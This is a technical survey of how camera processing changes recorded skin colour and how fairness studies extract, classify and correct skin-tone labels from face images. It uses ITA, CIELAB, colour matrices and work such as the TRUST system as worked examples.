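A tone curve changes a picture's contrast, typically by compressing the brightest and darkest areas so that the scene fits the range of a screen. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Afifi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Samsung's research laboratory in Toronto, describes a design that follows the usual order of steps: a brightness gain, one tone curve for the whole picture, further curves that vary from place to place, a colour adjustment, and encoding for display. Small neural networks choose the settings for each picture. The design can also render the same raw file in several styles, so one exposure of one face can yield several skin colours.

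The curve changes colour as well as brightness when the camera applies it to red, green and blue separately. Afifi and colleagues use the formula

f(x) = xᵃ / (xᵃ + (c(1 − x))ᵇ)

where x is a channel's linear value between 0 and 1, and a, b and c shape the curve. If all three are 1, nothing changes. With a and b at 1.3 and c at 0.7, a moderate increase in contrast, the skin in the example goes from (0.30, 0.18, 0.12) to (0.346, 0.181, 0.107). Its L* rises by only 1, but a* goes from 9 to 12 and b* from 16 to 21, so the skin becomes more vivid. ΔE is about 6, three times the barely visible difference.

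If a camera applies a single known tone curve, that curve can be reversed. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) treats both the tone curve and the colour matrix of its test camera as invertible for this reason. Processing on commercial phones is harder to reverse because the tone curve varies between pictures and within each picture, and the file seldom records it. Undoing only the standard sRGB encoding therefore does not recover the linear light values.

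Newer phones use local curves to brighten a dark face without overexposing the background. Borek (2024), in *Equity in Camera Technologies*, a plain-language account of the tests with ten printed faces, reports that Google's Pixel 6 Pro did better than the three webcams and two newer phones from other makers. Google says it changed the phone's automatic white balance and exposure to suit a wider range of skin colours. Local brightening gives people with darker skin better portraits, but an evaluator can no longer use a grey card beside the head to check the brightness of the face. If the phone brightens only the face by a factor of 1.5, the skin in the example goes from an L* of 52 to 62 and from brown to intermediate, while the card still has the right value.

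For its *Smartphone portrait photography and skin-tone rendering study*, DXOMARK, a company that rates cameras, photographed 83 people in 405 scenes in 2023. Thirty professional photographers, ten of the company's own experts and the people photographed judged the pictures. According to DXOMARK's *How biases in technology could affect image quality and user satisfaction*, pictures of people with darker skin consistently got lower ratings from viewers of every skin colour. The ratings measure satisfaction, so they are evidence of a problem with how phones render darker skin, but they don't give its size in units of L*.

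Retouching software can change skin much more than the rest of a picture. *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (2026) tested a small neural network on deliberately degraded versions of 70 portraits. The network's output was too green by an average of 7.0 units of a* on skin, but only 0.8 elsewhere. A shift of 7 units would raise the hue angle of the skin in the example from 60° to 82° but would not change its ITA, which omits a*. The network's lightness errors, which averaged 12 units of L* on skin, would still affect the ITA. Correcting the green cast on skin made the rest of the picture 3.7 units too red, so an evaluator could not have judged the skin's colour error from the background before or after the correction.

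### Noise reduction and JPEG compression

Cameras usually reduce noise before white balance by blending each pixel with similar neighbours. The blending is generally stronger in dim light, when the camera raises its gain. It permanently removes pores and fine texture but mostly preserves the average colour of a cheek. In very dark pictures, however, noise can upset the balance between the colour channels as well as the texture. In the 2026 comparison of people and prints, Borek and colleagues found larger hue errors in the raw images with the least exposure, which they attribute to this imbalance.

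Finally, the camera rounds each channel to one of 256 levels and compresses the file. For the example skin, one level of blue is about 2% of the linear blue value, which is negligible. With a tenth of the light, one level is about 6%. Averaging over thousands of pixels cancels most of the rounding error, so the error matters mainly for small, dark faces.

JPEG compression discards fine detail and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, a technique called chroma subsampling. Colour from lips, hair or the background then spreads a few pixels into the neighbouring skin. Software cannot restore the original values, but on a large face the damage is confined to the edges, so a patch from the middle of the cheek avoids most of it. On a face only 20 or 30 pixels wide, few skin pixels are far enough from an edge to be unaffected.

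## Extracting one skin colour from a face image

A portrait can contain a hundred thousand skin pixels in many shades, but a fairness test needs one label for each person. The software that produces the label usually works in seven steps:

1. Find the face and rotate it upright.
2. Mark the pixels that show skin.
3. Drop the eyes, lips, hair, shadow and shine.
4. Combine the remaining pixels into one colour.
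5. Convert that colour to CIELAB.
6. Compute L*, the individual typology angle (ITA) or the hue angle.
7. Assign a class.

Some pipelines swap steps 4 and 5, and researchers have made different choices at almost every step.

### Finding the face and the skin

Face detection rarely fails on good portraits. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) ran the open-source tool Dlib on nearly 2,000 police mugshots, and it missed eight faces. Alignment matters more when the software samples fixed places on the face. Schneider and colleagues sampled a square from each cheek. Each square was 15% of the face's width across (60 pixels on a face 400 pixels wide) and started 18% of the width in from the side and halfway down the face. If the head turns, the far square can land on an ear, hair or the wall behind.

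To use the whole face, the software has to mark every skin pixel. Krishnapriya and colleagues used BiSeNet, a neural network trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs with each part of the face labelled. Thong and colleagues' method classifies about three-quarters of the people in those photographs as having light skin, so the network saw fewer darker faces in training and may outline them less accurately. Mistakes in the outline change the measured colour. If a tenth of the pixels in the average come from a beard that reflects a tenth as much light as the skin, the ITA of the example skin from earlier sections falls from 7° to about 0°.

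Many pipelines then apply a colour test. Krishnapriya and colleagues converted each pixel to YCbCr, an encoding that separates brightness (Y) from blue (Cb) and red (Cr) components. They kept a pixel only if its Cr was between 136 and 173 and its Cb between 77 and 127. They set no limits on Y because brightness varies with the light, and they found that Cb and Cr were similar in Black and white faces.

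However, Cr depends on brightness when software computes it from sRGB values. In full light the example skin has a Cr of 145 and passes the test easily. Its Cr falls to 138 in a quarter of the light and to 135 in an eighth, where the test rejects it. If a person's skin reflects half as much light, the test rejects it in a quarter of the light. The test therefore tends to remove shaded pixels, and more of them from darker faces, which makes the average too light.

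### Leaving out shadow and shine

Thong and colleagues remove shadow with k-means, an algorithm that sorts pixels into a chosen number of groups of similar colour. They make five groups and discard the two darkest, which are likely to contain shaded skin and facial hair. They find the most common L* and hue angle in each remaining group, then average these values, weighting each group by its size. The method doesn't rely on landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, so it also works on faces seen from the side.

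Shiny pixels are among the lightest, so this procedure keeps them. If a fifth of the kept pixels had the shine from the earlier example, which raised L* from 52 to 62, the average L* would be 54. The ITA would rise from 7° to about 15°, and the skin colour category would change from brown to tan.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, took the same idea further with close-up photographs of skin lesions. They took eight small patches from the edges of each photograph and used the one with the highest ITA. Lesions are mostly darker than the skin around them, so the lightest patch should be healthy skin. They also expected this choice to reduce the effect of lighting.

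Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, tested that expectation on 10,000 computer-generated skin images with known melanin content and 18 lighting conditions. They compared the lightest-patch method with one that took the median colour of all healthy skin, using perfect outlines of the lesions, and one that used the largest colour cluster.

| Method | Correlation of ITA with melanin | ITA variance explained by melanin | Extra variance explained by lighting |
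|---|---|---|---|
| All healthy skin | 0.71 | 50% | 23 points |
| Largest colour cluster | 0.68 | 47% | 21 points |
| Lightest patch, after calibration | 0.62 | 39% | 31 points |

The lightest patch was the most sensitive to lighting. None of the methods classified skin type well. Averaged over the six types, they classified 27% to 29% of images correctly, compared with 17% for guessing. Photos of real faces also involve curves, shadows and unknown cameras, which these images did not include.

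### Averaging the pixels

Suppose a shadow halves the light on part of a cheek, so that the lit skin has an ITA of 7° and the shaded skin −44°. If the shadow covers 40% of the cheek, the mean of the linear light values gives an ITA of −11° and the median gives 7°. If it covers 60%, the mean gives −22° and the median −44°. Small patches of hair or shine have little effect on the median, but it jumps once the shadow covers more than half the cheek. The mean changes gradually, but it gives a colour that neither part of the cheek has.

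The order of the calculations matters less. With half the cheek in shadow, averaging linear values gives an ITA of −16°, averaging the sRGB values gives −19°, and averaging the ITA of each pixel gives −18°. Taking the median L* and the median b* separately has another drawback, because the two values probably come from different pixels (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*).

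Some researchers avoid reducing the skin to one number. Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, keep the ITA of every pixel and compare whole distributions. This preserves natural variation across the skin, but also variation caused by uneven lighting.

### When a blue cast makes b* negative

Skin normally has a positive b*, but a blue cast from the light or the camera can push it below zero. The usual ITA formula then gives a meaningless angle, because the ordinary arctangent uses only the ratio of L* − 50 to b*, which is negative whichever of the two is negative. A variant called arctan2 uses the sign of each value.

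| L* | b* | ITA with arctan | Class | ITA with arctan2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2 | 85° | very light | 85° | very light |
| 72 | −2 | −85° | dark | 95° | very light |
| 38 | 2 | −81° | dark | −81° | dark |
| 38 | −2 | 81° | very light | −99° | dark |

A change in b* from 2 to −2 moves a light face from the lightest class to the darkest, and a dark face from the darkest to the lightest. Averaging can hide this error. If half the pixels of the light face have a b* of 2 and half have −2, the mean ITA is 0°, which is classed as brown.

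Kalb and colleagues found the problem in a standard collection of 10,015 skin lesion images. They ran Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's procedure with both functions, and about 21.6% of the images were in the lightest class with arctan2 but in a darker class with arctan.

The arctan2 function corrects the sign of the angle, but the angle can still misrepresent skin colour when b* is close to zero. A face with an L* of 52 and a b* of 1 has an ITA of 63° with either function, which classes it as very light. The problem is worse in black-and-white photographs, where b* is zero and the angle is 90° or −90° depending only on brightness. Researchers who collect faces from the web therefore usually remove black-and-white photographs first.

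### Where one class ends and the next begins

The final step turns the number into a class, and studies draw the limits in different places. Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, split ITA into eight classes, the darkest of which starts at 10°. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used six classes with the same starting point for the darkest. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, a study of software that guesses emotions from faces, used three classes, with "dark" below 30°. Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, the workshop version of the mugshot study, set limits 25° apart between 50° and −50°. The example skin, with an ITA of 7°, would receive these labels:

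| Scheme | Label for an ITA of 7° | Position from the lightest |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' classes | brown | fifth of six |
| Kinyanjui and colleagues | dark | last of eight |
| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | type 6 | last of six |
| Cabanas and colleagues | dark | last of three |
| Krishnapriya and colleagues, workshop version | type III | third of six |

Two studies that report results for "dark" skin may therefore be describing very different people.

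Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, object to any preset classes, because skin colour is continuous and standard classes may split or dilute the group a system treats worst. Their algorithm searches for the group boundaries that make the outcome under study differ most between groups. This can reveal a badly affected group, but it also makes the measured gap as large as possible, so an evaluator should confirm the gap on new photographs. The researchers report that their findings for a given model were stable across two face collections.

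### Software against human raters on mugshots

Krishnapriya and colleagues tested their pipeline on MORPH, a collection of mugshots taken against a grey background that reflects 18% of the light. They used only photographs of African-American men, so that differences in race and sex would not affect the results. They chose 982 photographs from pairs of different men with middling similarity scores, and 967 from pairs with the highest scores, where false matches occur.

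Three people independently rated each photograph on six steps modelled on the Fitzpatrick scale. All three agreed on 36% of the first set of photographs and 31% of the second. Showing the raters example faces for each step did not make them more consistent. The researchers then corrected each photograph's colours by multiplying its red values by 119 divided by the background's average red, and did the same for green and blue. This cancels the colour and strength of the light if the same light falls on the face and the background. The raters became slightly more consistent, and every pair was within one step on at least 89% of the photographs.

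The researchers used the majority rating as the human label, or the middle one if all three differed. The software applied BiSeNet and the YCbCr test to the corrected photographs, averaged the remaining pixels and computed the ITA. The standard ITA classes overlapped heavily with the human ratings, so the researchers set new class limits to suit these photographs. The software then matched the human label on 56.4% of the first set and 54.9% of the second, and was within one step on at least 96% of each.

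Refitting the limits raises agreement by design. If most photographs that people rated V have an ITA between two values, using those values as the limits of type V guarantees many matches. A fairer test would set the limits using half of the men and measure agreement on the other half. The refitted limits also suit only this camera setup and these raters.

The workshop version reported much lower agreement. Six people rated 1,871 of the photographs, and the researchers used their rounded average as the human label. Although the limits were again chosen to fit the ratings, the software matched the label on only about 25% of photographs and was within one step on 73.7%. The average human rating was 5.2 and the average software rating was 4.2.

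This version also corrected the colours in linear values, multiplying them by 0.18 divided by the background average. That change probably explains little of the drop, because the conversion to linear values was a simple power function, so the two corrections give almost the same picture when the background is even. The raters and the ITA limits are more likely causes.

Agreement within one step is also a weak standard because the human ratings varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.65. If nearly all of them were IV, V or VI, roughly half must have been V. Labelling every photograph V would then have matched the raters exactly about twice as often as the software did, and almost always been within one step.

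Some of the largest disagreements involved men with bright highlights on the forehead, nose and cheeks, whom the raters scored as 6 and the software scored as 2. The raters saw the whole photograph, including the darker neck and jaw, while the software averaged only the skin of the face. Krishnapriya and colleagues also suspect that the raters knew they were looking at African-American men and adjusted their ratings.

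Five men appeared in four photographs each. The human label for each man varied by at most one step, while the software's label varied by up to two. The software rated one man 4 three times and 2 once. In the photograph rated 2, it had apparently counted some of his hair as background. Dark hair lowers the background average, so the correction brightens the face too much. If a tenth of the supposed background reflects 3% of the light instead of 18%, the corrected face is 9% too bright.

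### A million faces from Flickr

Skin colour is easier to measure in mugshots than in web photographs, which have no grey background. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, nevertheless measured it in about 970,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The IBM researchers used skin colour as one of ten ways to describe how varied the faces in a dataset are. They kept mostly frontal faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels.

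Their software computed the ITA of each skin pixel on the chin, the forehead and both cheeks. It smoothed the values, took the most common value in each region and averaged the four results. The most common value is less affected by a few odd pixels than the mean is, but like the median, it can jump between the values for lit and shaded skin.

Merler and colleagues justified using ITA partly by citing a study of 556 people in South Africa, in which ITA correlated strongly with melanin. But they computed ITA from ordinary photographs without correcting for the light or the camera. Their values averaged 14° with a standard deviation of about 45°, so if they were normally distributed, about one face in six would be in the class "dark".

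Krishnapriya and colleagues show seven faces from this collection as examples of wrong labels. All seven are classed as "dark", with ITA values from −40° to −85°. A dim photograph could produce such values. So could light skin with a slight blue cast, because Merler and colleagues' published formula uses the ordinary arctangent. We can't tell from the ITA alone which error occurred.

Krishnapriya and colleagues also show seven wrongly labelled faces from IJB-C, a face recognition benchmark of 3,531 people whose skin labels came from paid online workers. The wrong labels ranged from I to VI, so human labels from uncontrolled images can also be badly wrong. Krishnapriya and colleagues had also used IJB-C faces as examples for their own raters, but they picked those by hand.

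### Lightness and hue instead of ITA

Thong and colleagues adapted the Flickr method but replaced ITA with L* and the hue angle. They used L* for lightness because ITA and the hue angle both depend on b*, so an error in b* would affect both. They classed a face as light if its L* was above 60 and as yellow if its hue angle was above 55°, which gives four groups.

Hue separates people whom lightness alone would group together. In studio portraits of people who reported their own ethnicity, lightness (L*) alone distinguished most Black people from most white people. Asian people were mostly on the yellow side, while white and Latino people with similar lightness varied more in hue. In two large collections of web portraits, only 6.3% and 4.7% of faces were both dark and yellow.

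Because Thong and colleagues set out to measure apparent colour, they do not regard the change in L* under different lighting as an error.

A colour cast can also change a face's hue group. With the blue gain 20% too high, as in the previous section, the example skin would move from the yellow group to the red group. The shares of "red" and "yellow" faces in web photographs therefore depend on cameras and editing as well as skin colour.

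Cabanas and colleagues compared ITA with a lightness-and-hue measure on AffectNet, a web collection of faces with emotion labels. For the second measure, they put faces with an L* below 37 in the dark group and those above 67 in the light group. They then added a rule that moves certain brown colours to the dark group whatever their L*. It sets ranges for red, green and blue and requires a hue angle between 20° and 50°. The example skin in half the light has a hue angle of 60°, so it would stay in the medium group even though it meets the other conditions. The researchers set these limits by hand and note that they may need adjusting for other collections.

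They conclude that lightness and hue give more reliable groups, based mainly on looking at sample images and not on measurements of the people. The choice of method changed the results. In the dark group, the emotion software's precision for "surprise" (the share of its "surprise" answers that were right) was 0.83 with ITA groups and 0.12 with lightness-and-hue groups, although the software and photographs were the same. The second method put only 52 of the 2,864 test images in the dark group, spread over eight emotions, so a few faces changing group could cause such a difference.

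### The same photographs, different labels

Methods of extracting skin colour can disagree even on good portraits. Schneider and colleagues applied four methods to 827 studio portraits. One took the colour from the cheeks, another took it from the whole face with Thong and colleagues' clustering, and the other two repeated these after software had tried to remove the effect of the light. For 18.6% of the people, about 154, no single ITA class was the most common among the four results. For the others, the most common class could come from only two of the four methods.

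To break ties, the researchers used the whole-face method with light removal, which always chose the darkest of the tied classes. They expected this method to be the most accurate but had no instrument readings to confirm it. On the rendered digital head, the versions with light removal had median ITA errors of 13° and 15°, compared with 25° and 29° without it. Those errors indicate how much a colour changes in rendering, not how closely it matches the person's skin.

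Kalb and colleagues found larger disagreements among the methods that earlier studies had applied to the 10,015 lesion images. One method used a neural network to outline healthy skin, and another was Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's lightest-patch method. The neural network method assigned the second-lightest class to most images that the lightest-patch method put in the darkest class. The lightest-patch method assigned the lightest class to every image that the neural network method put in its two darkest classes. For another method, the published shares of lighter and darker skin add up to 107%.

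With arctan2 in place of arctan, the lightest-patch method and the network method both gave an ITA of 28° or less for only eight images. A dermatologist judged that these images probably showed skin of type III or lighter, so they were probably dark pictures of light skin. The collection may contain no dark skin, yet earlier researchers had used it to test whether software works equally well on dark skin.

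The choice of method also reversed the fairness result. Kalb and colleagues trained one system to classify lesions and grouped its results by skin type using three methods. With the network method, accuracy fell as skin got darker. With the lightest patch and arctan, accuracy was lowest for the lightest and darkest skin. With arctan2, it was lowest for the lightest skin and generally rose as skin got darker.

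Some researchers now train a neural network to predict the label instead of computing it from average pixels. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, report that older methods often do little better than chance on uncontrolled images. They trained their own network on 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people, labelled on the Monk Skin Tone scale. The network receives the whole photograph, including the background, which can provide clues about the light. Its predictions were within one step of the human label about 90% of the time, on a measure that gives extra weight to rare skin tones.

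Matias and colleagues used each person's photographs for either training or testing, but not both. Some earlier networks had reached 99% accuracy partly because the same people appeared in both sets, so a network could memorise a face or a background instead of learning skin colour. The new network still learned from human judgement, since one expert labelled all the people and two others checked a subset of 1,000. Any consistent error in the expert's labels would carry over to the network's.

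## Correcting a face image for its light and camera

Correcting a face image means estimating the colours the same skin would have under a standard light and camera. The face alone does not provide enough information to do this. A grey surface in the picture adds some, and a chart of known colours adds more. Without either, software has to estimate the light from the eyes or the surroundings, or learn the correction from photographs that people have labelled.

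### A grey surface in the picture

A neutral grey surface reflects the same share of the light at every wavelength. If that share is ρ, the surface has this linear value in each colour channel:

V_grey = k × ρ

Here k combines the strength and colour of the light, the exposure and the white balance gain for that channel. Skin in the same light has the value V_skin = k × r, where r is the value it would have under standard conditions. Dividing one equation by the other removes k:

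r = ρ × V_skin / V_grey

The evaluator does this separately for red, green and blue. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) describes the same step as a 3 × 3 matrix with nonzero numbers only on its diagonal and notes that this simple form assumes a single uniform light.

A lamp might give the example skin, (0.30, 0.18, 0.12), half the usual light, with 30% more red and 40% less blue in the mix. The camera then records (0.195, 0.09, 0.036), and the ITA is −24° instead of 7°. Under the same lamp, the camera records a wall that reflects 18% of the light as (0.117, 0.09, 0.054). Dividing 0.18 by each wall value gives gains of 1.54, 2 and 3.33, and multiplying the recorded skin values by these gains gives back (0.30, 0.18, 0.12).

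Strictly, the gains apply only to linear light values, but scaling stored sRGB values gives nearly the same result. The sRGB encoding is close to a power curve, in which the stored value is the linear value raised to the power 1/2.2, so multiplying a linear value by g multiplies the stored value by about g^(1/2.2). The ratio of the wall's expected stored value to its recorded one is about the same factor, so it can serve as the gain for stored values.

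The match is not exact because the real formula subtracts a small constant:

stored = 1.055 × linear^(1/2.4) − 0.055

For the example skin in half the light, scaling the stored values gives (0.306, 0.180, 0.118), and the ITA is wrong by about 0.1°. In an eighth of the light, red comes out about 9% too high and blue about 9% too low. A camera's tone curve can add larger errors.

The method also requires the wall and the face to receive the same light. If a lamp stands 2 metres in front of the face and 3 metres from the wall, the wall receives only 4/9 as much light as the face. The correction then makes the face 2.25 times too bright, which raises an L* of 52 to 73. In a booth where everyone sits in the same place, the error factor is the same, so the readings are too high but still rank people correctly from light to dark. The MORPH mugshots, with their 18% grey background, come close to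 this arrangement.

### Why subtracting the background's lightness is only approximate

A simpler correction is to see how far the wall's L* has moved from its expected value and shift the face's L* by the same amount. The lightness formula shows what goes wrong. Since L* = 116 × ∛Y − 16, it follows that

L* + 16 = 116 × ∛Y

If the light changes by a factor s, L* + 16 changes by a factor of ∛s. Adding the same amount to every L* value therefore cannot correct both light and dark faces. The table shows two faces and an 18% grey wall in half the light.

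| Surface | L* in full light | L* in half light | Corrected by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wall | 49.5 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Lighter face | 66 | 49.1 | 62.6 |
| Darker face | 34 | 23.7 | 37.2 |

Subtraction leaves the lighter face too dark and the darker face too light, so the gap between them is about 25 instead of 32. The exact correction divides the face's L* + 16 by the wall's L* + 16, multiplies the result by 65.5 (the wall's L* + 16 in full light) and subtracts 16. a* and b* also change by the factor ∛s, and shifting L* does not restore them.

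When the light hardly varies, the error is small. With 10% less light, the gap between the two faces shrinks only from 32 to 31. In a controlled setup, image lightness with a background correction has correlated at 0.92 with colorimeter readings.

### Fitting a colour matrix to a chart

Scaling the channels separately cannot undo errors that mix them. Suppose a camera's green channel records 90% of the true green value plus 10% of the red. On a grey wall, where red and green are equal, the recorded green is correct, so the error can't be detected there. On the example skin, the camera records a green of 0.192 instead of 0.18, which raises the hue angle from 60° to 68° and makes the skin look yellower than it is.

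A full 3 × 3 matrix, like the one inside a camera, can correct this. Its formula for green is:

G′ = m₁R + m₂G + m₃B

The correct weights for this camera's green channel are −0.11, 1.11 and 0.

To find all nine weights, the evaluator photographs a chart of patches with known colours. Let Q be a table with one row per patch that holds the camera's red, green and blue values, and P a matching table of the true values. The best matrix M minimises the sum of the squared differences between QM and P. At the minimum, a small change in any weight makes no difference to the sum, which gives Qᵀ(QM − P) = 0. Solving for M gives

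M = (QᵀQ)⁻¹QᵀP

The chart needs at least three patches whose colours are not mixtures of one another. Grey patches alone are not enough because their red, green and blue values are equal, so the three columns of Q are identical and QᵀQ has no inverse.

More flexible formulas fit the chart's patches better but may do worse on skin. Mao, Merkle and Allebach (2024), in *A Color Image Analysis Tool to Help Users Choose a Makeup Foundation*, placed a colour chart in selfies that people took under three lamps in a laboratory. They used 12 grey patches to undo the phone's tone curve. Then they sorted 35 patches into three groups by colour and fitted each group with a separate formula, whose 11 terms included squares and products of the colour channels.

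The average error on the patches was a ΔE of 1 or less for most images. However, each group had about 12 patches and the formula had 11 adjustable weights per output channel, so it was almost guaranteed to fit them closely. Mao and colleagues also left out five images with average errors above 3 and did not check the corrected skin colours with an instrument.

Navarro Navarro, Arriaga Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) show this risk in *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images for Laser Treatment*. They built a handheld camera with its own lamps and photographed 30 patches from a skin-colour palette, which they had also measured with a spectrophotometer. The average ΔE was 26.2 before correction and 6.6 after correction with a 3 × 3 matrix. A formula with squares and products reached 2.6 on the patches used to fit it but 9.3 on other colours, which is worse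 than the matrix.

The researchers chose a simpler method that shifts and stretches L*, a* and b* until their averages and spreads match those of the reference colours. It reached 4.6. They fitted the calibration under the lamps of one device, so it should hold only for that device, although they say it makes the results accurate regardless of illumination. An expert labelled 128 skin images for testing, and none was in the brown or dark class.

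### Matching a tablet and a phone to a reference camera

A second camera can replace the chart if both cameras photograph the same people. Kang and Kim photographed 965 Korean people from the front with a professional camera, a tablet and a phone. They averaged all the pixels in boxes on the forehead, both cheeks, the chin and the area between the eyebrows, which gave 4,825 readings per device.

They then fitted a 3 × 3 matrix, plus a constant for each channel, to bring the stored sRGB values of the tablet and the phone as close as possible to those of the professional camera. To avoid testing a matrix on the data used to fit it, they divided the readings into five parts and corrected each part with a matrix fitted to the other four. In a further analysis, they fitted a separate matrix for each of the five areas of the face.

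| Comparison with the reference camera | Tablet | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Average ΔE, uncorrected | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| Average ΔE, one matrix | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Average ΔE, one matrix per area | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Readings in a different ITA class, one matrix | 39% | 45% |
| Readings in a different ITA class, one matrix per area | 20% | 28% |

Kang and Kim measured colour differences with a revised ΔE formula and used 2 as the limit for clinical use. No uncorrected tablet or phone reading met that limit, and the closest differed from the reference by 3.45. The uncorrected skin was too dark and had much too little yellow, with an average b* of 14 to 15 against 29 on the reference camera. Correcting each device with its own matrix cut the average difference by 74% for the tablet and 61% for the phone.

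With a ΔE of 3.5 or 4.1, about two in five readings still fell in the wrong ITA class. Nearly all of these errors (98%) were between neighbouring classes, and the group's average was close to the boundary between tan and intermediate, where small errors are most likely to change the class. Using a separate matrix for each part of the face helped the forehead least. With the phone camera, 46% of forehead readings were in the wrong class with a single shared matrix and 40% with a matrix for the forehead alone.

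The study also reports the reliability of ITA across the three devices, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation comes from the skin. Reliability was already 0.72 without correction, and rose to 0.78 with one matrix per device and 0.93 with one per area. The measure ignores any constant difference between devices, so it does not show the benefit of removing one, even though such differences accounted for much of the original ΔE.

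The measure also counts differences between areas of the same face as real variation, so it is higher when devices record the same difference between chin and forehead. When Kang and Kim removed shadow and beard pixels, mostly from the chin, the figure for uncorrected pictures fell from 0.72 to 0.48, although the devices agreed at least as well as before. A reliability of 0.93 therefore does not show how well a corrected phone picture can distinguish one person's skin colour from another's.

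The correction also depends on conditions that a face recognition test may not meet:

- Kang and Kim had hundreds of matched pictures from each device, while an evaluator often doesn't know which camera took a photograph.
- The professional camera was in a room with lighting equipment, and the tablet and phone were in a waiting room with ceiling lights. Each matrix corrected the room and the camera together, so it may fail in another room.
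- The reference was itself a camera. Kang and Kim put its error at a ΔE of about 1 to 3, and they had no instrument readings of the skin.
- Everyone was Korean, with an average L* of about 65 on the reference camera. A least-squares fit pulls uncertain readings towards the average of the people used to fit it, so it could make much darker skin appear too light.

When applied to stored sRGB values, a matrix is also less accurate than grey scaling. The sRGB encoding is close to a power function, so scaling a channel's linear value is nearly equivalent to scaling its stored value by a different constant. This equivalence fails for a matrix, which adds channels together, because a power of a sum is not generally the sum of the powers.

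### Grey-world and the white of the eye

When there is no reference surface, software has to assume something about the scene. The grey-world method goes wrong when a face fills the frame. It also estimates only the colour of the light, not its strength, so it can't tell dark skin from a dim picture. *A New Method for Camera Auto White Balance for Portrait* starts from typical skin reflectance instead, so using its method to label skin colour would assume part of the answer.

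The white of the eye, or sclera, is a reference that does not depend on skin colour. Choi, Choi and Suk (2017), in *The human sclera and pupil as the calibration targets*, treated the sclera as approximately white to estimate the colour of the light, and the pupil as approximately black to estimate what the camera records for black. They compared the corrected skin colours of 348 Korean women with spectrophotometer readings, and the errors were significantly smaller than those of earlier methods for estimating skin colour. Maleš, Heđi and Grgić, in *Colour balancing using sclera colour*, found that white balancing with the sclera was more accurate than most other methods on their own set of photographs.

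The sclera can also indicate exposure. In *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025), Kabbani, Raja and colleagues took portraits of 17 darker-skinned and 57 lighter-skinned people under the same lighting, then used software to make the pictures too dark or too bright. They compared the distribution of pixel brightness between one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person, using a distance that is 0 when the distributions are identical. In the underexposed pictures, this distance was 0.05 for the sclera and 10.15 for the skin. *Robust Sclera Segmentation for Skin-tone Agnostic Face Image Quality Assessment* (2023) compares the left and right eyes to find pictures in which one side of the face is in shadow. Both papers use the sclera to judge the quality of a photograph, not to correct skin colour.

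A correction needs more precision than a quality check. If the eyelid shades the sclera so that it receives 10% less light than the cheek, scaling by the sclera makes the face 11% too bright and moves the example skin from an ITA of 7° to 15°, or from brown to tan. Allergies, infections and dry eyes can redden the sclera, which makes the corrected skin too green. When the face is small in the image, the sclera covers only a few pixels, and JPEG compression blends their colour with that of the iris and eyelids.

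### Estimating the light from the whole scene

To tell dark skin from dim light, Feng and colleagues built a system called TRUST, which uses the rest of the scene as well as the face. It estimates albedo, a map of the skin's colour without light or shade, in four steps:

1. A neural network receives the whole photograph and estimates the strength of the light in red, green and blue.
2. A face detector crops out each face.
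3. A second network receives the crop together with the estimated light strength, and predicts the albedo.
4. A third network estimates the direction of the light from the crop.

During training, the system multiplies its estimates of albedo and light and compares the result with the photograph. Any pair of estimates that multiplies to the right colours passes this test, so Feng and colleagues added a requirement that all the faces in one picture have the same light. If one face is darker than another, the system must then attribute the difference to skin. The requirement fails when one person stands in shadow, and it helps little when everyone in the picture has similar skin.

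Feng and colleagues also changed the range of colours that TRUST can produce. Many earlier methods relied on a face model that was built from scans of 200 white people and cannot represent dark skin well. Feng and colleagues built a new one from 54 scans that cover all six ITA classes. They trained TRUST on real photographs and 50,000 computer-generated images with known skin colours.

To test it, they placed 206 scanned heads in 50 virtual scenes, which gave 2,163 faces. The table shows the average ITA error in degrees for each skin class. MGCNet had the lowest average error of the earlier methods.

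| Method | All | Very light | Light | Intermediate | Tan | Brown | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGCNet | 21 | 20 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| TRUST with the older face model | 16 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 46 |
| TRUST with the balanced face model | 14 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

The balanced model cut the error for dark skin from 46° to 18° but roughly doubled it for light and intermediate skin. TRUST's average error of 14° is about as wide as the "light" class, so TRUST would often put a person in a neighbouring class. But its errors are similar for all skin colours, which matters when an evaluator compares groups.

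Feng and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. A version that received only the cropped faces had an average error of 14.7°, compared with 14.2° for the full system in this comparison. Including the scene therefore improved average accuracy only slightly. It mainly made the errors more even across the six classes, reducing the standard deviation of the class averages from 6.6° to 2.6°. The largest gain in accuracy came from training on computer-generated images with known skin colours, which reduced the crop-only version's error from 24.2° to 14.7°.

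These results come from computer-generated test images, in which all the faces share the same light by design. For real photographs, Feng and colleagues showed only example pictures. Schneider and colleagues ran TRUST, without retraining it, on studio portraits of one person each, so there were no other faces to compare.

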